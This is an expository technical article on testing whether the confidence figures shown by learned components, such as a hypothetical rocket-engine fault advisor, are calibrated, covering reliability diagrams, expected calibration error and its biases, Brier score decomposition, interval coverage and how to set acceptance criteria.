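# Verifying that confidence outputs from learned components are calibrated before operators see them

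## What a confidence output claims and when it is calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated when the probabilities they state match how often the forecast events happen. The idea comes from meteorology. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%. Aerospace engineers now need to make the same comparison because some aircraft and spacecraft software contains learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from hand-written rules. Along with its answer, a learned component often reports a confidence output, which may be a probability, an interval or an error estimate. The operator (a pilot, crew member or ground controller) sees this output and acts on it, so someone has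 to check beforehand that it matches how often the component is right.

An onboard fault advisor could monitor a rocket engine and display "valve fault, 95%". European launchers had no such system as of 2025; engineers diagnosed faults from telemetry after the flight. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for the electric actuators that move a reusable launcher's engine valves. A neural network compresses 14 sensor and command signals into a few features. Decision trees then use these features to detect and identify faults, and a last step converts the trees' scores into probabilities. The group has evaluated the design only on simulated data.

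### Where the number comes from

In a typical neural network classifier, the last layer produces one raw score z for each candidate fault. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

confidence in fault k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The display shows the largest softmax output. If the raw scores are 5 for a valve fault, 2 for a sensor fault and 0 for a power fault, softmax gives the valve fault 94.6%. Doubling all three scores leaves the diagnosis unchanged but raises the displayed figure to 99.7%. Softmax does not take into account how often the network is right. Basora and colleagues similarly say that classifier scores in general rank cases by how likely a fault is, but that a score of 0.8 need not mean the fault is present 80% of the time.

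A component that estimates a quantity, such as the time a valve takes to close, may instead output a mean and a standard deviation. The mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations is a 95% interval if the errors follow a bell curve, but often they don't. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) gives the example of a model whose stated 95% limit is really an 80% limit, because it lies above only 80 of 100 observed values.

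Agreement among several models gives another kind of confidence number. Engineers can train ten networks separately and treat the spread of their answers as uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) reviews this technique among others. If nine of the ten networks name the valve, 90% is the share that agree, not necessarily the chance that they are right. Networks trained on the same simulator will also share its mistakes. When Kuleshov and colleagues tested an ensemble of networks on eight data sets, its calibration error was about nine times as large on the worst data set as on the best.

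Language models can express confidence by writing a percentage. The percentages written by the models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) averaged 88% and tended, like people's, to be rounded to the nearest 5%.

### Noise in the data and ignorance of the model

A model can report 70% confidence for two different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the sensor signals, which can make a valve fault and a sensor fault look alike. More training data of the same sort will not reduce it, although another sensor might. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the model has little basis for any answer, for example because the engine is restarting at a temperature absent from the training data. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) recommends reporting the two separately. According to the paper, noise alone should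 not raise an alarm and still permits a reliable diagnosis, but a diagnosis made in unfamiliar conditions is unreliable.

A single percentage combines the two, and a calibration test does not separate them. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that dividing a model's total error into these parts would require knowing the best possible model. Testing calibration requires only a large set of answers with their confidences and the true outcomes, which is a large part of why engineers test it.

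### The definition

For a component that names a fault, the standard definition is the one that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

If a component is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 diagnoses it gives at 80% confidence should be right. It is overconfident if fewer are right than its confidence implies, and underconfident if more are. One wrong diagnosis at 95% doesn't show that a component is miscalibrated, because calibration describes accuracy over many cases. A claim of calibration must also specify which cases it covers, since an advisor can be calibrated for the faults that a simulator generates but badly miscalibrated for those that occur in flight. No real component is perfectly calibrated, so in practice verification is about how large the gap is between confidence and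 accuracy.

For numerical estimates the corresponding demand is that the true value y falls below the component's stated p-quantile (the value it gives a probability p of not being exceeded) in a fraction p of cases:

P(y ≤ stated p-quantile) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

A calibrated 95% interval contains the truth 95% of the time. Coverage is the fraction of cases in which an interval contains the truth.

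This second definition is weaker than it looks, because it averages over all cases, whatever interval the component reported for each. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) shows this with an object detector. The experiment attached random uncertainties, unrelated to the real errors, to the detector's position estimates and then applied the correction that Kuleshov and colleagues had proposed. The resulting uncertainties were almost perfectly calibrated by this definition, yet an operator would have been wrong to take a narrow interval as a sign of a good estimate.

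### Which answers, and which flights

The definition for named faults covers only the top answer. Suppose the advisor shows 90% for 100 valve-fault diagnoses and 100 sensor-fault diagnoses, and 98 of the valve diagnoses and 82 of the sensor diagnoses are right. The top answer is calibrated, because 180 of the 200 diagnoses are right, but the displayed 90% is too low for valve faults and too high for sensor faults.

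Classwise calibration requires the reported probability of each fault to match how often that fault occurs, including when it is not the top answer. Multiclass calibration is stricter and applies to the whole list of probabilities at once. Classwise calibration does not guarantee that the top answer is calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues construct 40 cases that satisfy the classwise condition, but among the 20 where the highest probability is 40%, only 7 top answers are right, when calibration would require 8. If a requirement specifies only that outputs be "calibrated", it is therefore unclear what the supplier has to show.

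A confidence output can appear calibrated overall but be miscalibrated in every subgroup. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes an imaginary forecaster who assigns each forecast to one of three students at random. One student always forecasts too high, another too low, and the third gives too wide a spread. When the forecasts are pooled, the stated and observed frequencies differ by at most about 0.3 percentage points, although every forecast is wrong. If the fault advisor's errors differed in the same way between engine start, steady burn and shutdown, it could pass an overall test while misleading the crew in each phase.

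The paper's remedy is complete calibration, which must hold in every subsequence of cases. Nobody can test this literally, because a narrow enough subgroup contains only one case. Engineers can instead specify the groups that matter, such as flight phases or individual fault types, before they test.

### Calibration, accuracy and sharpness

An advisor that is right 60% of the time and always shows 60% confidence is calibrated. One that is right 97% of the time and always shows 99.9% is far more accurate but poorly calibrated, because it makes thirty times as many errors as its displayed confidence implies.

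An advisor can also be calibrated without being useful. If 3 in 100 warnings turn out to be valve faults, an advisor that reports "valve fault, 3%" for every warning is perfectly calibrated for that fault, but the crew learns only the base rate and nothing about the engine in front of them. The advisor's output lacks sharpness, which is how concentrated the reported probabilities or intervals are. Gneiting and colleagues compare a forecaster who knows the current state of the atmosphere with one who knows only the long-run climate. Both are calibrated in the sense defined above for numerical estimates, but the second forecaster's 95% intervals are about 41% wider. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

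Calibration should be checked before sharpness, because sharpness depends only on the forecasts and a component can be very sharp while being wrong. Even when an advisor is calibrated and fairly sharp, operators can't tell from its confidence which of its 95% diagnoses are wrong. Gharoun and colleagues stress that averages over groups of similar confidence can hide errors that have the same confidence as correct answers.

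### Why trained networks are often overconfident

Guo and colleagues gave the best-known explanation for overconfidence in neural networks. Classifiers usually train on the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Once a network classifies a training example correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. Going from 95% to 99%, for example, cuts the loss on that example from 0.051 to 0.010. A large network can do this for nearly all of its training examples. On new cases it makes more mistakes, but its confidence stays high.

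One of the paper's image classifiers was a network 110 layers deep. During one stretch of its training, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the log loss on those images got worse because the network's probabilities had become less reliable. Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, as were networks trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), though the paper does not claim that these features cause the miscalibration.

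In theory the log loss should produce calibrated models, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) points out that this guarantee assumes unlimited data. Overfitting is also not the only cause of miscalibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that logistic regression, a very simple model, is overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters. It also cites work that attributes high confidence far from the training data, which for the fault advisor means on a fault nobody thought to simulate, to the rectified linear unit, a common building block of neural networks.

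Not every newer network shows the overconfidence reported in 2017. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models and found that several recent families were both accurate and well calibrated, and that architecture affected calibration more than size did. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that some still newer models are underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate on a standard image benchmark, with an average gap of 9.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. An older, less accurate model had a gap of 3.8 points. The pattern did not hold on four biomedical data sets, some of them small, which are probably closer to the data an aerospace team has. Hekler and colleagues leave the causes open.

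Overconfidence still occurs in recent models. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked two image classifiers and a language model through training or fine-tuning. In all three, calibration was best early, then worsened while accuracy barely improved. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a network for millimetre-wave sensing, reports overconfidence on all four of its data sets before correction.

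According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but the later training that turns them into assistants makes their calibration worse, partly because the reward models used there score confident answers higher whether or not they are right. The direction of the error can also change with the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that models were overconfident on logical reasoning and underconfident on science questions that they mostly got right. Whether the fault advisor's percentages are too high or too low therefore has to be measured on its own task, because it can't be inferred from the kind of network the advisor uses.

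### What the operator does with it

An operator who sees "valve fault, 95%" can accept the diagnosis, check it or override it. If the only choice is whether to act, the operator should act when the probability of a fault exceeds a threshold, which Silva Filho and colleagues give as the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If shutting down a healthy engine is four times as bad as missing a fault, the threshold is 80%.

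If the advisor is overconfident and shows 85% when the true probability is 70%, the crew shuts the engine down, with an average loss of 1.2 units (counting a miss as one unit). Waiting would have given an average loss of 0.7. If the advisor is underconfident and shows 70% when the true probability is 85%, the crew waits, with an average loss of 0.85, when shutting down would have reduced it to 0.6.

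For many faults, a miss is worse than a false alarm. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold for acting drops to 5%, and the deciding reading may be "valve fault, 6%", far down the list of candidates. A calibration test that covers only the top answer would not check that reading.

Checking is often the sensible middle course. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes Daphne-AT, an assistant for life-support faults that crews tried out in a NASA ground habitat. In a version then under development, if a clogged filter and a broken sensor would both explain the telemetry, the software prompts the crew member to look at the filter and then updates its diagnosis. That inspection seems unnecessary if the displayed confidence is too high. If it is too low, crew members use scarce time inspecting filters whose condition was already clear from the data.

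Operators are unlikely to correct for overconfidence or underconfidence unaided. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which only about a quarter of the volunteers given a miscalibrated assistant noticed which way it erred. Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be the safer error in fields such as medicine. That seems right where a second look takes little time or effort. But during an engine burn, when the crew has seconds to decide, ignoring a correct diagnosis because the display shows 60% can do as much damage as trusting a wrong one shown at 95%.

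## Measuring calibration on test data

Suppose engineers run the fault advisor on 1,000 test cases for which they know the true fault, and the advisor's display rounds each confidence to one of three levels.

| Displayed confidence | Advisories | Correct | Observed accuracy | Errors the display implies | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 546 | 91% | 30 | 54 |
| 80% | 300 | 234 | 78% | 60 | 66 |
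| 60% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 40 | 35 |

The advisor is right in 84.5% of cases, and its average confidence is 87%. Most calibration measures reduce a table like this one to a single number, and they differ in which information they discard.

### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots observed accuracy against confidence, so a calibrated advisor's points lie on the diagonal. Here accuracy is four percentage points below the diagonal at 95% confidence and two below at 80%, so the advisor is overconfident at those levels. At 60% confidence, accuracy is five percentage points above the diagonal, so the advisor is underconfident there.

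Most learned components produce a continuous score, so engineers first have to sort the cases into bins, such as ten bins each ten points wide. Silva Filho and colleagues warn against plotting each point at the centre of its bin. If the scores in a bin all lie near one edge, even a calibrated model's point can be half a bin width off the diagonal. Plotting each point at the bin's mean confidence avoids this.

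A reader also needs to know how many cases each point represents. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* illustrates this with error bars of one standard error, which for n cases with observed accuracy a is √(a(1 − a)/n). For the advisor, the standard errors are 1.2 percentage points at 95%, 2.4 at 80% and 4.8 at 60%. The 60% point is farthest from the diagonal but only about one standard error away, while the 95% point is more than three standard errors away.

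Errors can still cancel inside a bin. To reveal this, the same review describes a grouping diagram, which splits each bin's cases into two groups by their inputs so that the groups' accuracies differ as much as possible. It might show that the advisor's 95% confidence diagnoses are much less accurate during engine restarts. The diagram requires the input data for every case, which not every system records.

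### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ_k (n_k/N) · |a_k − c_k|

where group k has n_k of the N cases, observed accuracy a_k and mean confidence c_k. For the advisor this gives 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.035.

The displayed confidence is off by only 3.5 points on average, but a crew that accepts every diagnosis shown at 95% will accept almost twice as many wrong ones as it expects, 9% instead of 5%.

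Part of the trouble is that ECE measures gaps in percentage points. Accuracy four points below the stated confidence nearly doubles the expected error rate at 95%, but would raise it by only a tenth at 60%. The other part is that ECE averages the gaps across groups. An advisor that was perfectly calibrated in its 95% group but off by 8.75 points in the other two would also have an ECE of 0.035, yet it would be safer for a crew that skips checking only at 95%.

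ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits ECE into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, which add up to the whole. For the 1,000 advisories, the parts are 0.030 and 0.005, respectively. Reporting both takes no extra effort and seems worthwhile, since the two errors do different kinds of harm.

Finally, ECE takes no account of sharpness. A display that always showed 84.5% would have an ECE of zero on these cases.

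### Maximum and classwise error

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any group, but that group is not necessarily the dangerous one that ECE averages away. In the example, the maximum is 0.05 and comes from the 60% group, where the advisor is underconfident and the gap is about the size of the sampling noise. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that a bin with a single case can determine the value. The maximum is therefore worth reporting only with the size of its group and the direction of the gap, and preferably with a minimum group size.

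Both measures so far use only the fault that the advisor puts first. Classwise ECE uses the rest of the list as well. For each fault j, engineers bin all N cases by the probability given to that fault, whether or not it came top, and compare this with how often the fault was present. They then average the results over the K faults:

classwise ECE = (1/K) Σ_j Σ_k (n_kj/N) · |a_kj − c_kj|

Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with 30 cases and three classes. ECE for the top answers (0.21) is close to classwise ECE (0.18), but the largest gap is 0.30 for the top answers and 0.48 for one of the classes. The 0.48 gap comes from seven cases in which the classifier gave that class an average probability of 77%, though only two belonged to it. The top-answer calculation pooled these cases with better-calibrated ones from other classes.

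Averaging over classes can hide poor calibration on rare faults. Suppose the advisor gives a fuel leak a probability of 1% in each of the 1,000 cases, and 30 of them turn out to be leaks. Leaks are three times as common as predicted, but the gap is only two percentage points, which adds just 0.001 to classwise ECE when averaged over 20 candidate faults. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) defines a version that squares the gaps and weights each class separately, so engineers could give a fuel leak more weight than a failed lamp.

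Even classwise measures treat each fault separately. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019) argue in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* that the whole list of probabilities matters. Their example is a model that grades tumours from 1 to 4. One prediction gives the grades 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, and another 50%, 10%, 10% and 30%. A top-answer measure puts both in the same group, though the stated chance of a grade 3 or 4 tumour is 20% in the first and 40% in the second. Binning whole lists is rarely practical, because the number of bins grows so fast with the number of classes that most bins stay empty.

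### The Brier score and log loss

Scoring rules grade each prediction separately and need no bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the diagnosis was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − o_i)²

A correct diagnosis at 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The 1,000 advisories average 0.1247. (Silva Filho and colleagues follow Brier's original definition, which adds up the squared differences for every possible outcome. It would give 0.2494 here, so a requirement has to say which version it means.)

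The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the true chance of being right is q and the display shows p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p = q. Some other reasonable-looking scores, such as the mean absolute difference |p − o|, lack this property. Under that score, the advisor's top group gets 0.131 when the display shows 95% and 0.09 when it shows 100%, so tuning the advisor to it would make the advisor more overconfident.

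In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = Σ_k (n_k/N)(c_k − a_k)² − Σ_k (n_k/N)(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

Here a is the overall accuracy. The split is exact if all cases in a group have the same confidence, as they do on a display with fixed levels. For the advisor:

0.1247 = 0.0013 − 0.0076 + 0.1310

The reliability term, 0.0013, is the mean squared calibration gap, and zero is ideal. Resolution, 0.0076, measures how far the groups' accuracies are from the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty, 0.1310, depends only on how often the advisor is right. It is the score the advisor would get by always showing 84.5%.

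The split shows that the three confidence levels improve the score by only about 5% over that constant display, a weakness that ECE does not measure. Average confidence is 88% when the advisor is right and 81% when it is wrong, so the displayed confidence does little to help operators decide which diagnoses to doubt. Reliability makes up about 1% of the total, and removing the miscalibration entirely would lower the Brier score only from 0.1247 to 0.1234. A team that tracked only the total could therefore easily overlook a doubled error rate in the top group.

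Log loss, on which classifiers usually train, is also a proper scoring rule:

log loss = −(1/N) Σ_i ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

The advisor's log loss is 0.413. Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. The loss for a wrong diagnosis is 3.0 at 95% confidence and 6.9 at 99.9%. At 100% it is infinite, so a single such case makes the average infinite. If the display showed its top group at 99.9% and nothing else changed, the Brier score would rise by 3%, to 0.1285, and log loss by 44%, to 0.597. Log loss is therefore better at detecting extreme confidence. Like the Brier score, it depends on both accuracy and calibration, so a change in it doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

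### How the bins change ECE

A display with three fixed levels needs no bins, but the software behind it usually computes a continuous score. Suppose that 300 of the diagnoses displayed at 95% had an unrounded score of 94% and were right 288 times, while the other 300 scored 96% and were right 258 times. With two equal-width bins, ECE for the 1,000 advisories is 0.025, because the underconfidence at 60% cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere. With 10 or 15 bins, it is 0.035. With 20 bins, a bin edge at 95% separates the two halves of the top group, and ECE rises to 0.047.

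Kumar and colleagues prove that the binned calibration error can be lower than the true error but never higher, because errors in different parts of a bin offset each other. They also show that for any set of bins there is a data set on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. That case is contrived, but the effect also appears in practice. For an image classifier tested on 25,000 images, the binned error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies in which the number of bins could change which of two models appeared better calibrated.

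Machine learning practitioners usually group predictions into 15 confidence bins of equal width. The top bin then runs from 93.3% to 100%, so it can hold both a diagnosis shown at 94%, which implies 60 errors in 1,000, and one shown at 99.9%, which implies one error in 1,000. Modern models also put most of their predictions at the high end, and *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) notes that the last few bins often get nearly all the weight in expected calibration error (ECE).

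Equal-mass bins, which each contain the same number of cases, divide crowded regions of the confidence range more finely. However, bins in sparse regions become very wide, and one might run from 40% to 80%.

### Why a calibrated advisor scores above zero

Adding bins can make an estimate of expected calibration error (ECE) less accurate, because each bin then holds fewer cases and its observed accuracy becomes noisier. ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so chance deviations in opposite directions add up instead of canceling.

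Even if the advisor were perfectly calibrated, with the same three groups, chance alone would produce gaps averaging about 0.7 points at 95%, 1.8 at 80% and 3.9 at 60% in a test of 1,000 cases. The expected ECE would be 0.014. With only 100 cases in the same proportions, it would be 0.042. A perfectly calibrated advisor would typically have a higher ECE in that small test than the overconfident one did in a large test, so an ECE is hard to interpret without the number of cases.

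Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulating perfectly calibrated predictions with the same spread of confidence as a real image classifier's. With 200 cases and 15 equal-width bins, ECE was systematically well above zero. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE is least accurate for the components that are best calibrated. For badly calibrated models, ECE could be too high or too low, depending on the bins and the number of cases. Roelofs and colleagues suggest reading ECE as "estimated" calibration error.

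### Estimators that repair the bias

The simplest repair is to subtract the gap that noise alone would produce. Meteorologists devised this debiased estimator, and Kumar and colleagues brought it into machine learning. It applies to the squared error:

debiased squared error = Σ_k (n_k/N) · [(c_k − a_k)² − a_k(1 − a_k)/(n_k − 1)]

Without the second term in the brackets, this is Murphy's reliability term, which is 0.00133 for the advisor. The correction lowers it to 0.00085, so the root-mean-square gap falls from 3.6 points to 2.9. The breakdown by group is more useful than the total because it shows that, once noise is subtracted, nearly all the measured miscalibration is in the group that the crew trusts most. The 95% group contributes 0.00088, the 80% group −0.00005 and the 60% group 0.00002. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the number of cases needed grows with the square root of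 the number of bins when the correction is used, and in proportion to the number of bins when it isn't.

Roelofs and colleagues propose a sweep estimator that chooses its own bins. It adds equal-mass bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next, on the assumption that a sensible model is right more often when it is more confident. It had less bias than the debiased estimator in realistic simulations, and more when the model was perfectly calibrated. Both beat ordinary ECE. Across ten image classifiers, using ordinary ECE to choose a method of correcting the confidences led to the best method three times, and using the sweep estimator led to it seven times.

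Other estimators do without bins. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort the cases by confidence and multiply the error of each case by the error of its neighbour:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ_i (o_i − p_i)(o_{i+1} − p_{i+1})

In the advisor's top group, each error is 0.05 for a right diagnosis and −0.95 for a wrong one. If 95% of the diagnoses were right, the errors would average zero, and so would the products of independent pairs. With 91% right, the errors average −0.04 and the products average 0.0016, the squared calibration gap. The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and is close to it as long as the gap does not vary sharply with confidence.

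Widmann and colleagues' kernel calibration error also multiplies errors in pairs, but it uses pairs from the whole data set and weights each pair by how similar the two predictions are. Because it can compare whole lists of probabilities, it tests the strictest form of calibration without bins, and it has unbiased estimators. But its value is hard to interpret. Widmann and colleagues say that all the usual calibration measures lack a meaningful unit, so they turn their estimates into significance tests. Berta and colleagues disagree about ordinary ECE, which they consider directly interpretable. They seem right about the unit, since an ECE of 0.035 means 3.5 percentage points. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the operator does at each confidence level.

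No estimator works for every model that outputs continuous scores. Chatterjee and Barber state that for any estimator there are some data on which its expected value is wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2, where c is a confidence level inside a continuous range that the model can output. At c = 0.5 this is 0.125, however many cases engineers collect. In practice, engineers have to assume that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence. A display with a few fixed levels avoids the problem because many cases share exactly the same value. This is a good reason to specify fixed levels in the design, although the test then covers only the displayed number, not the score behind it.

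### Which estimator is most accurate

In *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021) made what they describe as the first systematic comparison of ECE estimators. They generated 45 synthetic data distributions and trained four kinds of simple classifier on samples of 300 cases. They treated the ECE calculated with 2,000 bins on two million further cases as the true value, then measured each estimator's error on test sets of 30 to 500 cases.

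For top answers, an estimator based on kernel density estimation was best at almost every test-set size. It replaces bins with a weighted average of cases with similar confidence, giving closer cases more weight. For classwise error, no estimator was clearly best. Many estimators performed similarly above 300 cases, but with very small test sets all were so poor that Posocco and Bonnefoy advise against measuring calibration at all.

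A different kernel estimator, however, had a much larger bias than any of the binned methods when Roelofs and colleagues tested it on confidence distributions modelled on ten image classifiers. Its smoothing rule had worked on an artificial example but didn't suit predictions crowded near 100%. Equal-mass bins did worse than equal-width bins for Posocco and Bonnefoy but consistently better for Roelofs and colleagues. This may be because Posocco and Bonnefoy looked at near-worst errors in small samples, where random scatter matters a lot, while Roelofs and colleagues looked only at bias. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) concluded that it was still unclear how to pick the best estimator for a limited data set.

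The comparison by Berta and colleagues is the most realistic so far. They took the predictions of 344 classifiers trained on real tabular data, modelled how the outcomes depended on those predictions, and drew new outcomes from the model. This meant they knew the true calibration error. Each test set had about 900 to 10,000 cases.

They also introduced their own estimator, V-ECE. It uses four fifths of the test cases to learn whether each confidence should move up or down, checks that direction on the remaining fifth, and repeats the process until each fifth has been used for checking. If the learned direction is wrong for some confidence level, that level lowers the estimate. Noise therefore tends to lower V-ECE, whereas it raises ordinary ECE.

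With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators, and the existing kernel method overestimated the error 99% of the time. With two classes, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was about as accurate as the standard version of V-ECE. Most estimators that learned and measured on the same cases overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for the V-ECE variants. But V-ECE estimates were typically only 84% of the true error with two classes and 72% with more. These figures may not apply to a fault advisor, because many of the two-class models were already well calibrated and the "true" errors came from a fitted model.

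V-ECE tends to underestimate calibration error, which is a problem for safety evidence because it makes a bad component more likely to pass. A high V-ECE is therefore stronger evidence of miscalibration than a low V-ECE is of good calibration. Engineers who report V-ECE should also report equal-mass ECE, with the number of bins and cases.

### Distance to calibration

Even with unlimited data, ECE can also change sharply when the reported confidences barely change. In an example adapted from Błasiok and colleagues, suppose the fault advisor meets two equally common situations. In one there is never a valve fault and it reports 49.9%, and in the other there always is one and it reports 50.1%. Without binning, ECE is 0.499, because each reported value always goes with the same outcome. If the advisor reported 50% both times, a change no operator would notice, ECE would be zero. Binning the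 original values makes the result depend on the number of bins. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both values fall in the middle bin and ECE is about zero, while with an even number, a bin edge at 50% separates them and ECE is about 0.5.

Their alternative is the distance to calibration, the smallest average change in the reported probabilities that would make the predictor perfectly calibrated. In this example it is 0.001. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that this distance never jumps. If the predictions move by 0.001 on average, the distance changes by at most 0.001.

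Computing it exactly requires knowledge of the inputs as well as the predictions and outcomes. From predictions and outcomes alone, according to *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026), nobody can estimate it to better than a quadratic factor (roughly, 0.01 might stand for 0.1), and the smooth calibration error is essentially the best substitute:

smooth calibration error = max over w of |(1/N) Σ_i w(p_i)(o_i − p_i)|

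The weight w(p) can be anything from −1 to 1 but cannot change faster than p. For the 1,000 advisories, the best weights are −1 at 95% and 80% and −0.8 at 60%, which give a value of 0.026. This is lower than the ECE of 0.035 because overconfidence and underconfidence at nearby levels partly cancel. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) provides an algorithm fast enough for large test sets.

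For teams that want to keep their bins, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the bin edges by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the resulting ECE. The sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration. With 15 bins, this adds 0.067, nearly twice the advisor's ECE, so the bound is useful only with narrow bins and a lot of data.

Distance to calibration solves the problem of jumps but not the problem in the advisor's top group. Changing a displayed confidence from 99.9% to 99% moves it by only 0.009 but multiplies the stated error rate by ten. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on the right measure. When the outputs are meant for operators, any single number is probably the wrong thing to look for.

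### Coverage and width for numerical estimates

For numerical estimates, the counterpart of the reliability diagram is the coverage curve, which plots how often intervals contain the true value against their stated level. Suppose the advisor also estimates how long a valve takes to close, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation 25% larger than the advisor states. On 1,000 cases, its 50% intervals would contain the true time about 410 times, its 80% intervals 695 times and its 95% intervals 883 times. The whole curve would lie below the diagonal because the intervals are too narrow. The true time would fall outside the 95% intervals in about 12% of cases, instead of the stated 5%.

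Coverage has to be reported with interval width, because any estimator can reach 95% coverage if its intervals are wide enough. If the advisor's stated standard deviation is 20 milliseconds, its 95% intervals are 78 milliseconds wide, but they would have to be 98 milliseconds wide to cover 95% of outcomes. An estimator that ignored the telemetry and always gave the historical range might need 157 milliseconds for the same coverage. Only the width shows that the 98-millisecond intervals are more informative than the 157-millisecond ones.

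The interval score combines coverage and width in one proper scoring rule. It is the width of the interval plus a penalty for each miss. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the interval. Like the Brier score, it is good for comparing designs but does not show what is wrong with a particular design.

Average coverage can be correct even if interval widths are unrelated to the errors, as the object detector with random uncertainties showed. Engineers should therefore also compute coverage separately for narrow and wide intervals, and count the misses on each side. A 95% interval should fall below the true value in 2.5% of cases and above it in 2.5%. If all the misses are valves that closed later than the interval allowed, overall coverage can still be 95%, but these late closures occur in 5% of cases instead of the stated 2.5%.

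### What to report for a display that operators act on

No single measure is enough, but the list doesn't have to be long. For a fault advisor it could be:

- a reliability diagram with one point for each displayed level, with counts and error bars
- the stated and observed error rates for the highest confidence level, broken down by named fault and flight phase where there are enough cases
- ECE, split into overconfidence and underconfidence, with a debiased estimate and the number of cases and bins
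- the Brier score with its three parts, and log loss if the display can go above about 99%
- classwise results for any fault serious enough that the crew would act on a low probability
- for numerical estimates, the coverage curve, the interval widths and the misses on each side.

The Brier score is included mainly for its resolution term, because a display that always showed the same confidence could pass every calibration check on the list. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) similarly argues for plotting sharpness along with calibration error. In its experiments, two methods of correcting confidences were hard to tell apart on a plot of calibration alone.

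The highest confidence level needs its own figure because operators are most likely to act on it without checking, so a wrong diagnosis there is least likely to be caught. ECE gives this level no special weight. If the top group is small, it hardly affects the average. For example, in a 1,000-case test, 20 advisories shown at 99%, five of them wrong, would add less than 0.005 to the ECE. If the group is large, as with many neural networks, it dominates the average, but the result is still in percentage points and looks harmless.

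The figure should be an error rate or, preferably, a count, so that nobody has to convert it. For the advisor, the count would be 54 wrong diagnoses out of 600 shown at 95% confidence, compared with the 30 that this confidence level implies.

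## Deciding whether a finite test is enough to pass

In the example test, 54 of the 600 diagnoses that the fault advisor displayed at 95% confidence were wrong, whereas a calibrated advisor would get about 30 wrong. Whether this counts as a failure depends on how many errors the project team agreed to accept before the test. If engineers set the limit after seeing the results, they can nearly always find a measure, a choice of bins or a subset of cases on which the advisor passes.

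### Writing the acceptance criterion

The acceptance criterion is the written condition that the results must meet, and it has to define what counts as a correct diagnosis. The advisor might display "valve fault" when inspectors later find that both the valve and its position sensor had failed, or it might display "sensor fault" for two seconds and then switch to "valve fault". Engineers could reasonably count either case as right or wrong. When only 5 errors in 100 are allowed, a few such cases can change whether the advisor passes.

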